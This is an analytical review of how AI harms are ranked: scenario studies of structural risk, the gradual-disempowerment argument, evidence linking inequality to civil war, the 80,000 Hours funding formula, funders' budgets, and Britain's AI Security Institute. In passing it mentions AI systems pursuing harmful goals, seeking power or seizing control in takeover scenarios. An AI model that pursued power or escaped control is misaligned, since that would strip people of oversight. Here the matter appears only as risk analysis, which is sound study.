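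The model in *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) gives a more precise way to divide the work. It finds that steering technology towards helping workers does more good where safety nets are less efficient. As AI makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering grow until a critical point, then shrink, and more redistribution becomes the better policy. This supports the narrow scope in a rich country with a good welfare system, or in a future where human labour is worth very little, but much less in today's world. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's population has any social protection. A call-centre worker in a country without unemployment insurance cannot rely on redistribution at home, and that country's government may have little power to tax an AI company in San Francisco.

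The other objection is that gradual harm may become irreversible, for instance if the people who gain most from AI acquire enough political influence to block redistribution. Inequality could then meet OpenAI's last criterion, because redistributive taxes are not a feasible remedy if no legislature will pass them. Defenders of the narrow scope can reply that voters have years to respond to falling wages but only days to respond to an engineered virus. That difference is a good reason not to let an agency block a model over its predicted effect on pay.

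It is a weaker reason to exempt developers from reporting, because voters and governments can use those years only if they notice what is happening. Developers can see which tasks customers give their models well before any effect appears in employment statistics. Anthropic publishes some of this information in its Economic Index, but concedes that data from one company "cannot tell the whole story".

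## Scenario studies in which inequality leads to instability

If the people who gain most from AI can block redistribution, inequality becomes a political harm as well as an economic one. Most rankings miss such links because they score each harm separately. Several researchers have studied the links directly, and their work gives reasons to rank inequality as more severe than its direct damage alone would justify. But the evidence for the most important link, from inequality to political violence, is weak for inequality between individuals and much better for inequality between ethnic groups or regions.

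### Rating scenarios by impact and likelihood

Analysts long sorted AI risks mainly into misuse and accidents, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that some dangers fit neither category. For example, if AI made it easier to find an enemy's hidden nuclear missiles, both sides might become more willing to strike first, even though nobody had misused AI and no system had failed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for a structural perspective, which looks at how AI changes the conditions under which people and states compete, and how those conditions shape AI.

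*Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022; published in *Futures* in 2023) was an early attempt to rate structural risks alongside others. It divides risks into four classes: misuse, accidents, structural risks, and "agential" risks from AI systems that pursue harmful goals. The researchers described the future along 14 dimensions, such as how fast AI advances and who develops it. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions, which makes 15,116,544 combinations.

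Respondents came from AI companies, universities, defence and intelligence, and online AI safety forums, and ranged from self-described experts to people with basic knowledge. They rated how likely each condition was and what impact it would have on "society and security". The team received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many people found harder to judge. Average scores run from 0 to 1.

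| Condition | Nearest harm | Impact | Likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI arms race between states | Destabilisation | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Misuse: more cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance | Security and information harms | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Monopolisation by technology companies | Power concentration | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Failures of AI systems | Accidents | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Structural: AI takes over decisions, military escalation becomes likelier | Destabilisation | 0.58 | 0.61 |
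| Economic disparity | Economic inequality harms | Not rated | Not rated |

The arms race has the highest impact in this table, but the study can't rank cyberattacks against disinformation because they share one score. It also can't rank economic inequality. Its definition of structural risk mentions military escalation and declining values but not jobs or wages, so the fairly low impact score for structural risk doesn't cover them.

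The likelihood scores are not ordinary probabilities either. The scores for misuse, failures and structural risk add up to 197%, even though the three are competing answers to the question of which risk will dominate. Kilian and colleagues had told respondents to judge each condition independently, and described the task as ranking rather than prediction.

A bigger problem for studying links is that the team gave each pair of conditions the average of its two scores, so no pair can score higher than its more severe condition. Misuse during an arms race therefore gets an impact of about 0.79, less than the arms race alone. But if an arms race leads states to launch more cyberattacks, the two together should be worse than either.

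An algorithm then grouped 1,120 pairs into four scenarios. In the mildest, countries turn inward, AI stays fairly weak and cyberattacks are the main danger. In another, technology companies gain power as states lose it, while AI changes society faster than institutions can manage. The scenarios are useful prompts for planning, but the algorithm grouped pairs by similar scores, so the groupings are not evidence that one condition would cause another.

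In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, published two years later, Kilian (2024) divides structural risks into three kinds by cause. The first starts with social conditions, as when competition pushes a company to release an untested model. The second starts with the technology, as when recommendation algorithms polarise voters. The third is a feedback loop. For instance, disinformation makes people distrust what they read, so a government floods the internet with its own AI-written messages, and trust falls further.

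To track these changes, Kilian proposes an index covering how fast AI spreads, how far companies and armed forces integrate it, what governments do about it, and how dependent people become. Falling demand for human labour would count under dependence. The index would measure pressure on society but would not estimate how much harm that pressure causes.

Kilian considers structural dynamics "a more pressing and near-term challenge to international security" than bad actors and accidents. This is hard to test because Kilian also says that structural forces underlie most misuse and accidents, so a list that ranks "structural risk" against "cyberattacks" may be comparing a cause with its own effect. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that a category defined by especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

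### One decisive event or many smaller harms

Philosophers have asked whether smaller harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. In an accumulative catastrophe, many lesser harms weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The trigger could be a modest event that a healthier society would have survived.

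Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and few new ones have appeared. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. Surveillance has eroded trust in government, and networks of hacked household devices attack power grids. A ranking would normally list these harms separately, and perhaps none would be catastrophic alone.

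The 40% figure is an assumption of the story, not a forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median economist expected labour-force participation to fall by about an eighth by 2050, even with rapid AI progress. The two figures measure different things, since people whose jobs disappear can find others, but the 2040 scenario still assumes a much harsher labour market.

Whether small harms accumulate depends on how fast society repairs them. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but doesn't estimate their speed or say where the threshold for collapse lies. Suppose AI adds *d* units of damage each year and society repairs a share *r* of the accumulated damage. The damage then levels off at:

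D = d ÷ r

If AI does 5 units of new damage a year and society repairs 20% of the existing damage each year, the total never exceeds 25. If society repairs only 5%, the total rises towards 100. If society collapses at 50, the first society never collapses and the second collapses in year 14, although AI does the same new damage to both. Someone who expects retraining, elections and better security software to repair enough of the damage will reject the accumulative scenario without disputing any of the individual harms.

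### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a route that doesn't need a final shock. People could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state little by little, with no hostile AI and no single transformative advance. The argument has roughly five premises:

1. States and firms serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
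2. AI becomes able to do most of this work more cheaply.
3. Competition pushes firms and states to replace people, even where their leaders would rather not.
4. People who are no longer needed lose bargaining power, and institutions pay less attention to their interests.
5. Losses of influence in one area make it harder to resist losses in others, until people can no longer reverse them.

The first premise has some historical support. Scheve and Stasavage found in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that countries taxed the wealthy most heavily around wars they fought with mass armies, when governments needed ordinary people to serve. Oil states, whose governments can rely on oil revenue instead of taxing workers, are a less certain example. Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth is associated with less democracy. But Haber and Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods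 in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general effect of this kind.

Pensioners are a good counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet governments in rich democracies treat them well because they vote. Votes might protect everyone else in the same way after AI takes their jobs. The reply is that elections also rely on people whom the state needs, such as officials who count votes honestly and soldiers who refuse to fire on crowds. If AI replaced these officials and soldiers too, a government that lost an election would find it easier to stay in power.

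The second premise goes well beyond what most economists expect. Their median forecast is that workers would still receive 45% of American output in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, so employers would still need a great deal of human labour. The fifth premise is the hardest to check, because nobody has observed a society in which AI did most of the work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both this argument and Kasirzadeh's scenario for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted. The objection matters most for scenarios with severe disruption, because mass unemployment could lead voters to restrict AI and a collapsing economy would have less money for chips and data centres. An interruption might come too late to restore people's influence, but a scenario that assumes this needs to include a reason for it.

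### Two chains of causes

Engineers check chains like these with event trees. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that an event tree starts from one event, such as a reactor losing coolant, and branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. The probability of a whole branch is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. If four steps are each 50% likely in this sense, the chance that all four happen is about 6%, so a scenario can be plausible at every step and still unlikely as a whole.

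The table breaks down two possible links between economic and security harms.

| Path | Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job loss to unrest | AI cuts jobs or pay | Disputed |
| | New work and benefits don't make up the loss | Little so far, depends on policy |
| | People who lose out protest or back radical parties | Good, from earlier technologies |
| | Protest turns violent or weakens the political order | Mixed |
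| Cyberattack to unequal loss | AI makes an attack possible or worse | Good that attackers use it, poor on the added damage |
| | Losses spread beyond the target | Good |
| | Firms with few reserves or alternatives suffer most | Some |
| | Inequality between households grows | Very little |

On the first path, the best evidence that lost work leads to protest comes from the riots of English farm workers in the early 1830s, which Caprettini and Voth studied in *Rage Against the Machines* (2020). Riots were about twice as common in parishes with threshing machines, which did work that had kept labourers employed through the winter. Farmers might have bought machines where labour relations were already bad, so the researchers also used soil type, which affected how useful the machines were, to isolate their effect. The machines still appeared to cause riots, but less so where workers could find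 other jobs. The second step on the path, whether new work makes up for the loss, may therefore determine whether the third happens.

In modern democracies, the reaction may come through voting. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found the effect described in their title, *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*, in a study of 13 western European countries. Voting for a radical party is an ordinary use of democracy, though, and is destabilising only if the party goes on to weaken the political order.

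Job losses could also cause unrest by straining public finances, as one member of the Delphi panel feared. *Austerity and Anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) found that riots, demonstrations and other unrest in Europe tended to increase after governments cut spending between 1919 and 2008. If AI reduced income tax receipts and governments responded with cuts, people who had kept their jobs might protest too. Governments could avoid such cuts by taxing AI profits.

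On the second path, losses can spread from the companies attacked to their customers, as they did in the 2017 NotPetya attack. The malware first hit organisations in Ukraine, then disrupted companies around the world. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates Without Borders*, compared customers of the affected companies with similar firms and found that the attack's effect on customers amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more, while cash reserves and bank credit helped firms cope.

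Unequal losses between firms do not necessarily make households more unequal. After criminals disabled the American medical payments company Change Healthcare in 2024, 55% of respondents to an American Medical Association survey said they had used personal funds to cover their practices' expenses. These losses were serious, but most doctors are well paid, so to show that the attack increased inequality, researchers would have to trace the losses to receptionists who missed wages or patients who went without care.

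### Inequality and civil war

Researchers have written the most about the last step of the first path, from grievance to violence. Most studies compare countries over decades to test whether unequal ones have more civil wars. They usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it.

Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, studied 161 countries from 1945 to 1999 and found no clear effect of income inequality on civil war. Collier and Hoeffler (2004) found none either in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War*. But Bartusevičius (2014), in *The Inequality–Conflict Nexus Re-examined*, looked only at popular rebellions, leaving out conflicts such as coups, and found that rebellions were more common in countries with greater inequality of income and education. Income data are also poor or missing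 for many countries at war, which could hide a real effect.

Average income predicts civil war much better than inequality does. In Fearon and Laitin's results, countries with $1,000 less income per person have 41% higher annual odds of a civil war starting. If the relationship is causal, AI could make civil war less likely by speeding up growth in poor countries, even while widening inequality within them.

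Studies of inequality between groups find stronger effects. *Inequalities, the Political Environment and Civil Conflict* (Østby, 2008) used household surveys from 55 developing countries to compare the average possessions of ethnic groups and regions. The estimated probability of conflict was about three times as high in a country with extreme inequality between ethnic groups (the 95th percentile) as in an average one. For inequality between regions, it was about 2.5 times as high.

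In *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011) combined maps of where ethnic groups live with local estimates of economic output. In highly unequal countries, groups much richer or much poorer than the national average fought more often than groups near it. Poor groups may resent their treatment, while rich ones may want to stop subsidising the rest of the country.

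Inequality between groups probably matters more than inequality between individuals because groups already have leaders, organisations and a shared identity, while a laid-off clerk may have little in common with a laid-off translator in another city. The group studies can't fully rule out that past fighting caused the inequality by making some groups poor. They also draw mostly on poorer countries, so a threefold increase there is weak evidence about the risk in Denmark or the United States, where civil war is very unlikely to begin with.

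Forecasts of AI-driven inequality mostly concern inequality between individuals, such as the share of wealth held by the richest tenth, so the weaker findings apply to these forecasts. AI could still widen gaps between groups. If one region depends on call centres, or one ethnic group holds most of a country's clerical jobs, automation would hit people who are already able to organise. The main labour-market studies compare occupations, ages and employers, so they don't show whether AI is widening gaps between regions or ethnic groups.

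### Counting each effect once

In a hypothetical example of how these links affect a ranking, AI-driven inequality causes 10 units of direct harm and raises the probability of a civil conflict from 2% to 3%. The conflict would cause 1,000 units of harm, so the added inequality raises the expected harm from conflict by 10 units, from 20 to 30.

| Method | Inequality | Conflict | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
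| Score each harm by its own damage | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Assign damage to its cause | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Credit inequality with its effects, but leave them under conflict too | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Scoring inequality without the conflict it causes gives it half the weight it deserves as a target for prevention. The figures in the last row can help in choosing a single harm to eliminate, because ending the inequality would save 20 units and preventing all conflict would save 30. Adding them would count 10 units twice, since doing both would save only the real total of 40.

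The strength of the link between inequality and conflict matters more than the method. If inequality between individuals has no effect on conflict, inequality's full score falls from 20 to 10. If AI instead created extreme inequality between ethnic groups and raised the probability of conflict from 2% to 6%, the score would rise to 50.

The Delphi ratings mix these methods because some experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey included a risk's knock-on effects in its score and others didn't. Correcting the scores would require knowing how much one risk raises the probability of another, which the World Economic Forum's map of connected risks doesn't show either.

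To estimate how much inequality adds to the chance of conflict, researchers could ask forecasters for that chance twice, once assuming high inequality and once assuming low inequality, with the same AI progress in both cases. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks for forecasts of authoritarian rule under different rates of AI progress. But faster progress would change surveillance, weapons and growth as well as inequality, so those forecasts can't isolate the effect of inequality.

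## How research funders choose between AI risks

Severity rankings such as the Delphi study's leave out the cost of reducing each risk and how many people already work on it, so funders need other ways to choose grants. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest private funder of AI safety work, often compares problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Other funders start with what workers and communities say they need.

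### A formula for the next dollar

The careers charity 80,000 Hours has published a precise version of the framework, which it developed from Coefficient Giving's original. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* multiplies three ratios:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

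Multiplying three ratios, importance, tractability and neglectedness, gives the good done per extra dollar. Importance is how much better the world would be for each percent of the problem solved. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved by each percent increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from one extra dollar, which is larger when a field has little money. The percentage of the problem solved cancels between the first two ratios, and the percentage increase in resources cancels between the last two.

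In the following example, all the numbers are invented.

| | Cyberattacks | Falling wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| Current spending per year | $5 billion | $20 million |
| Share solved by doubling the spending | 2% | 1% |
| Good done per 1% of the problem solved | $5 billion | $500 million |
| % of the problem solved per 1% more spending | 0.02 | 0.01 |
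| % more spending per extra $1 million | 0.02 | 5 |
| **Good done per extra $1 million** | **$2 million** | **$25 million** |

In this example, cyberattacks are ten times as harmful as the wage problem and twice as tractable. But the next million dollars does 12.5 times as much good when spent on wages, because it adds 5% to the budget for wages and almost nothing to the budget for cyberattacks.

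Work on cyberattacks should still get more money in total. 80,000 Hours thinks returns probably diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of a budget solves about the same share of the problem. If so, the next dollar does equal good on either problem when spending on cyberattacks is 20 times spending on wages (500 × 2% ÷ (50 × 1%) = 20). With $5 billion going to cyberattacks, funders should prioritise work on wages until it receives $250 million a year. After that, they should divide new money 20 to 1 in favour of cyberattacks.

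A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *in some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest*, describes a similar gap between the value of one more contribution and the ideal total investment. In its example, two people disagree about how much an extra worker would reduce a risk, and the first person's estimate is ten times the second's. Yet the second person, who considers the risk harder to reduce, probably wants humanity to invest about 10,000 times as much in it as the first does.

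### How 80,000 Hours ranks attacks, power concentration and job loss

80,000 Hours publishes a list of the world's most pressing problems, with reasons but no numerical scores. In January 2026, Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted it as a numbered list, with AI systems that seek power first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third.

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* that it had added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list. It considers them important because surveillance, persuasion and control technologies could let a small group or an authoritarian leader entrench their rule, with little chance of recovery. It also considers the problem neglected, calling it "a completely new field with only a handful of people working on it".

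AI-enabled attacks appear in two places. The entry on engineered pandemics mentions that AI may make biological weapons easier to create, and "catastrophic AI misuse" is one of several emerging challenges, alongside gradual disempowerment and the moral status of digital minds. Job loss and economic inequality have no entry of their own on the main list, but they are part of the argument about power concentration. *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* explains that automation could concentrate power partly by reducing the value of human labour.

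The scoring table in the framework article helps explain why job loss is missing. It converts different kinds of benefit into points, with two points for every factor of ten:

| Points | Reduction in extinction risk | Gain in world output per year | Gain in income of the poorest 2 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 1% | $100 trillion | $3 trillion |
| 12 | 0.1% | $10 trillion | $300 billion |
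| 10 | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $30 billion |
| 8 | 0.001% | $100 billion | $3 billion |

Preventing a 1% fall in American pay, about $120 billion a year, would score about 8 points if nobody else gained from the fall. Removing a 1% chance of extinction would score 14, and the six-point difference means it is a thousand times as important. An economic harm would have to cost $100 trillion a year, most of the world's output, to match it. Anyone who accepts this scoring and a 1% risk of extinction will rate extinction as far more important, even if the evidence on wages improves.

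80,000 Hours warns that the exchange rates are extremely uncertain and that the table does not fully reflect its current thinking. It also takes a longtermist view, which gives great weight to future generations. But it argues that AI risks and pandemics would plausibly still come first for someone who cared only about people alive today, provided that person expected transformative AI as soon as 2030. Someone who rejected both longtermism and that forecast would have less reason to put AI at the top, and might prefer global health.

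### Coefficient Giving's two budgets

Coefficient Giving has quickly expanded its work on catastrophic AI risks. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its separate biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in part of 2026. These figures are commitments, some of which will pay out over several years.

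A copy of the fund's web page kept by Longterm Wiki describes the fund's subject as "serious risks from misuse, accidents, loss of control, and other problems". AI-enabled attacks clearly belong under misuse. The description doesn't name power concentration, though it could be one of the "other problems".

Economic disruption comes under a different budget. In the summer of 2026, Coefficient Giving invited proposals on how to protect health and prosperity if AI transforms the world, and expected to spend $10–30 million. Its *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* limits the call to outcomes that are "not catastrophic or human extinction-level but still discontinuous". One concern is that AI could automate call centres and software outsourcing, which would close off a route out of poverty and widen the gap between countries. Suggested projects include a quarterly tracker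 of jobs and pay in exposed industries, and research on how poor countries could raise taxes if wages shrink.

To judge importance, the call's reviewers may ask whether a project addresses a major implication of transformative AI. For tractability, they consider whether the team is likely to produce something useful on time. A project counts as neglected if, without the grant, it would not happen or would happen more slowly or less well. In the formula, neglectedness depends instead on how much money the whole field has. A project in a crowded field can therefore pass the call's test if nobody else would fund it.

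The $1 billion is 33 to 100 times the size of the call, but this doesn't mean that Coefficient Giving considers catastrophic risks that many times as important. Because the budgets are separate, a plan to protect call-centre workers competes for money mainly with proposals on health and development, and never with proposals on alignment. Coefficient Giving also chose to start small in a field where it says it has no firm view of what the best proposals will look like.

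### Funders that start from workers and communities

Humanity AI is a coalition of American foundations that pledged $500 million over five years when it launched in October 2025. On 10 September 2026, it opened a $10 million funding call for American nonprofits (Humanity AI, 2026). Projects must be led by the communities they serve and address education, labour and the economy, or the humanities, arts and culture. The aim for labour and the economy is to have AI "enhance, rather than replace, how people work". The coalition thus gives weight to who sets a project's goals, which the formula does not include.

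The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has made the largest single pledge on economic effects. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba commit an initial $250 million to measuring AI's effects on the economy, helping workers through the transition, and designing ways to share the gains, including sovereign wealth funds and taxes that adjust automatically if labour's share of income falls. They argue that the changes will be huge, that there is less time than usual to prepare, and that existing statistics are inadequate for answering basic questions about who gains. These arguments address importance and something close to neglectedness, but Siddarth and Zaremba don't score either one or compare economic effects with other risks. They expected to announce the first projects later in the year.

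Anthropic funds empirical research on a smaller scale through its Economic Futures Program, which it launched in June 2025 with grants of $10,000 to $50,000. On 17 August 2026, OpenAI also announced support for 14 outside projects on economic opportunity and resilience, in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*.

Much larger sums go to practical help for workers. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US, a nonprofit founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, started in June 2026 with more than $500 million for training and education. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation are among its partners. In October the Rockefeller Foundation launched a coalition to help Americans find and keep work. The coalition's partners had committed more than $800 million of a $1 billion goal, according to *Rockefeller Coalition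 Seeks $1 Billion to Help Americans Find Jobs* (EconoTimes, 2026).

AI companies, or foundations that own shares in them, fund several of these programmes. These funders have more data and money than most others, but they also have an interest in how researchers describe the harm. The OpenAI Foundation promises to pay for independent measurement, but how independent it is will depend on who controls the data and who decides what to publish.

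### Pledges, grants and what the totals leave out

The next table shows how far each sum has got.

| Funder | Purpose | Amount | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, 2025 | $351 million | Committed |
| Coefficient Giving | The same, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Expected commitments |
| Coefficient Giving | Health and prosperity, 2026 call | $10–30 million | Planned |
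| OpenAI Foundation | Economic effects of AI | $250 million | Pledged |
| OpenAI Foundation | Community groups, 2025 and 2026 funds | $100 million | Awarded |
| Humanity AI | Community-led projects, 2026 call | $10 million | Offered |
| RAISE US | Training and education | Over $500 million | Available at launch |
| Rockefeller coalition | Finding and keeping work | Over $800 million | Committed by partners |

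The OpenAI Foundation has paid out much less than it has pledged. Early in 2026, Taylor said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in health, jobs, AI resilience and communities. In 2025 it had awarded about $41 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology news site. That total covers all its programmes, including disease research.

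The OpenAI Foundation's community grants are also weak evidence of how it views inequality. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million for community services, arts and journalism. Funding a local newspaper that experiments with AI, for example, may benefit the town, but it doesn't support research on wages.

The *ai safety funder bulletin* lists what private funders gave for work on catastrophic risks in 2025 and what its compiler expects them to give in 2026. The rows add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but many entries are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The compiler puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, while Coefficient Giving reports $351 million. The figures probably differ because they cover different funds.

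The three large economic programmes (the OpenAI Foundation's pledge, RAISE US and the Rockefeller coalition) total about $1.55 billion if none of the money overlaps. The common impression that funders spend far more on catastrophic AI risks than on economic harm therefore depends on whether job training counts, because training makes up much of the economic total, while research and policy work make up much of the safety total. The $1.8 billion for safety also covers one year, while the economic sums may cover several.

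Some grants fund work on both AI safety and the economic effects of AI. Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget includes $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that is adding programmes on the economics of AI. That work will count towards a total for "AI safety" but probably not towards one for "AI and labour".

Public research money is even harder to divide by risk. The British government announced £8.5 million in May 2024 for research on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. In July 2025, its AI Security Institute and several partners announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. These figures cover only named programmes and leave out general computer security research, much of which also protects against attacks that use AI.

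Totals for AI research funding probably leave out more of the work on labour, because economists who study AI often work on general economics grants or university salaries and depend on data that governments collect for other reasons. For instance, the cost of the official records used in Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study would not appear in any total for AI research. A small official figure for "AI and work" therefore wouldn't mean that few people study the subject.

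### Whether rankings have influenced grants

Coefficient Giving says it is spending much more because experts now expect transformative AI sooner, capabilities are improving rapidly, AI companies' revenue is growing and more philanthropic money may become available. It doesn't cite a ranking of AI harms. Its reasons support acting quickly on AI, but they don't show whether a dollar should go to preventing cyberattacks or protecting wages.

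Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled in 2025, before Saeri and colleagues published the Delphi results, so the published results could not have influenced that increase. The 2026 increase came after publication, but nothing in the announcement connects it to the panel.

Siddarth and Zaremba don't cite a risk ranking for the OpenAI Foundation's economic programme. Raimondo's reason for founding RAISE US is closer to a claim about severity. She told Boak she was worried about "a certain level of unemployment that could destabilize our country and our democracy", but she didn't compare this risk with other AI risks.

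The clearest documented influence is that of Forethought's research on a new list by 80,000 Hours, which ranked power concentration second. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports that 80,000 Hours described Forethought's work as a main influence on the list. 80,000 Hours wrote the list to guide people's careers, so it may change where people work without changing where funders send money.

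80,000 Hours also names Coefficient Giving as one of its main sources of research and advice, so a donor might mistake their similar priorities for two independent judgements. Funders can also influence rankings, since Open Philanthropy helped pay for the AI Impacts survey.

Public announcements are incomplete evidence of how funders choose. Grantmakers may have read the Delphi study or the forecasts and discussed them in private, and they have little reason to cite a survey in a press release. But the public evidence that risk rankings have influenced grants is weak. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive seem to have had more influence.

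### Objections to the framework

Critics complain that the framework favours problems for which someone can produce an estimate. This seems at odds with the 80,000 Hours list, which puts AI takeover first and omits wages, even though researchers can measure wages much better than the chance that AI systems will seize power. A large guess can affect the formula's result as much as a good measurement. Defenders reply that the method treats a 10% chance of solving a whole problem like a certain solution to a tenth of it, so hard-to-measure work is considered fairly. That is a good reason to include such problems, but it doesn't make the guesses more reliable.

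Errors in the three ratios also multiply, so if each ratio is ten times too high, the answer is a thousand times too high. 80,000 Hours therefore treats a difference of 3 points or less as a close call and is reasonably confident only when the difference is at least 4 points, a factor of 100. In the invented example, wages come out ahead of cyberattacks by a factor of 12.5, or about 2.2 points, so by this rule the funder shouldn't be confident about the choice.

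*Evaluation Frameworks* makes the more basic objection that funders want to know how much good their own money will do, and that the three factors are only a proxy for this. Someone who could directly estimate what share of a problem an extra dollar would solve wouldn't need a separate figure for neglectedness, because that figure cancels out. 80,000 Hours agrees that direct estimates of cost-effectiveness are sensible where the data exist, but it uses the three factors for subjects such as political advocacy and original research, where such data usually don't exist.

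Neglectedness is a useful shortcut only if returns diminish. Returns may not diminish for a campaign to pass a wage insurance law, for instance, which could achieve nothing until it has enough money to win. 80,000 Hours thinks such cases are exceptions that are more common within single organisations than across whole fields.

AI safety funders already have to consider crowding. If private funding rises from about $550 million to $1.8 billion, the neglectedness score falls by about one point, and the next dollar does less than a third as much good, other things being equal. Coefficient Giving replies in effect that other things aren't equal, because it is finding many more projects worth supporting. It also says that staff time is now the main limit on its work, which suggests that labor may be scarcer than funding for some problems.

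How broadly a funder defines a problem can change the answer even more. Suppose the funder in the example replaces "falling wages due to AI" with "job and wage losses from any cause". The expected harm rises to $500 billion, current spending rises to $10 billion, and doubling that spending would still solve 1% of the problem. An extra $1 million now does only $500,000 of good, which is less than the $2 million for cyberattacks, so the order reverses.

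80,000 Hours acknowledges that well-chosen narrow problems score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could exploit this. It recommends using the same definition of the problem for all three factors. This prevents a funder from combining the harm of all job losses with the small budget for addressing AI-related ones, but it doesn't determine which definition to use. A narrow definition is better for choosing a particular grant, as long as the funder defines the other risks just as narrowly.

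It is hard to judge how many people already work on a problem such as power concentration. The field looks new if only people who study AI-enabled power grabs count, but crowded if competition lawyers, tax campaigners and election monitors count too. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people who work on a problem directly, then lowers the tractability score if others have already taken the easy opportunities. This requires an estimate of how much those others have achieved. For AI's effects on wages, someone would have to judge how much existing unemployment insurance, trade unions and tax policy would help with a kind of job loss that may not have happened yet.

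## What governments, companies and the public pay attention to

Experts' risk rankings seem to have had little influence on grants, and they only loosely match what governments, companies and the public pay attention to. The British and American governments have set up institutes that focus on security risks, which experts rate highly. Large companies often mention AI-enabled attacks in public but almost never mention power concentration, which experts rate about as highly. The public worries more about present harms than about extinction, even after reading about extinction.

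### Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its staff test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office.

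Kyle (2025) gave two more reasons for the name change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. Kyle wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the change matched "public expectations" of such a body. The letter cited no polls and no ranking of AI harms. Kyle also warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so the new name did not exclude loss of control.

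The institute's remit no longer includes bias and freedom of speech. When it opened in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. Kyle told MPs, in a statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a team can spend most of its time on security and still lose permission to work on bias. Kyle said other work in the department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was still "deeply concerned", as The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported.

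Kyle did not list jobs or wages among the subjects that the AI Security Institute would drop, and its researchers have piloted a study of AI's effects on a representative sample of British workers. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute supported the government's AI and the Future of Work Unit. In the same exchange, a peer complained that the government did not appear to have tested a scenario in which AI destroys jobs much faster than it creates them.

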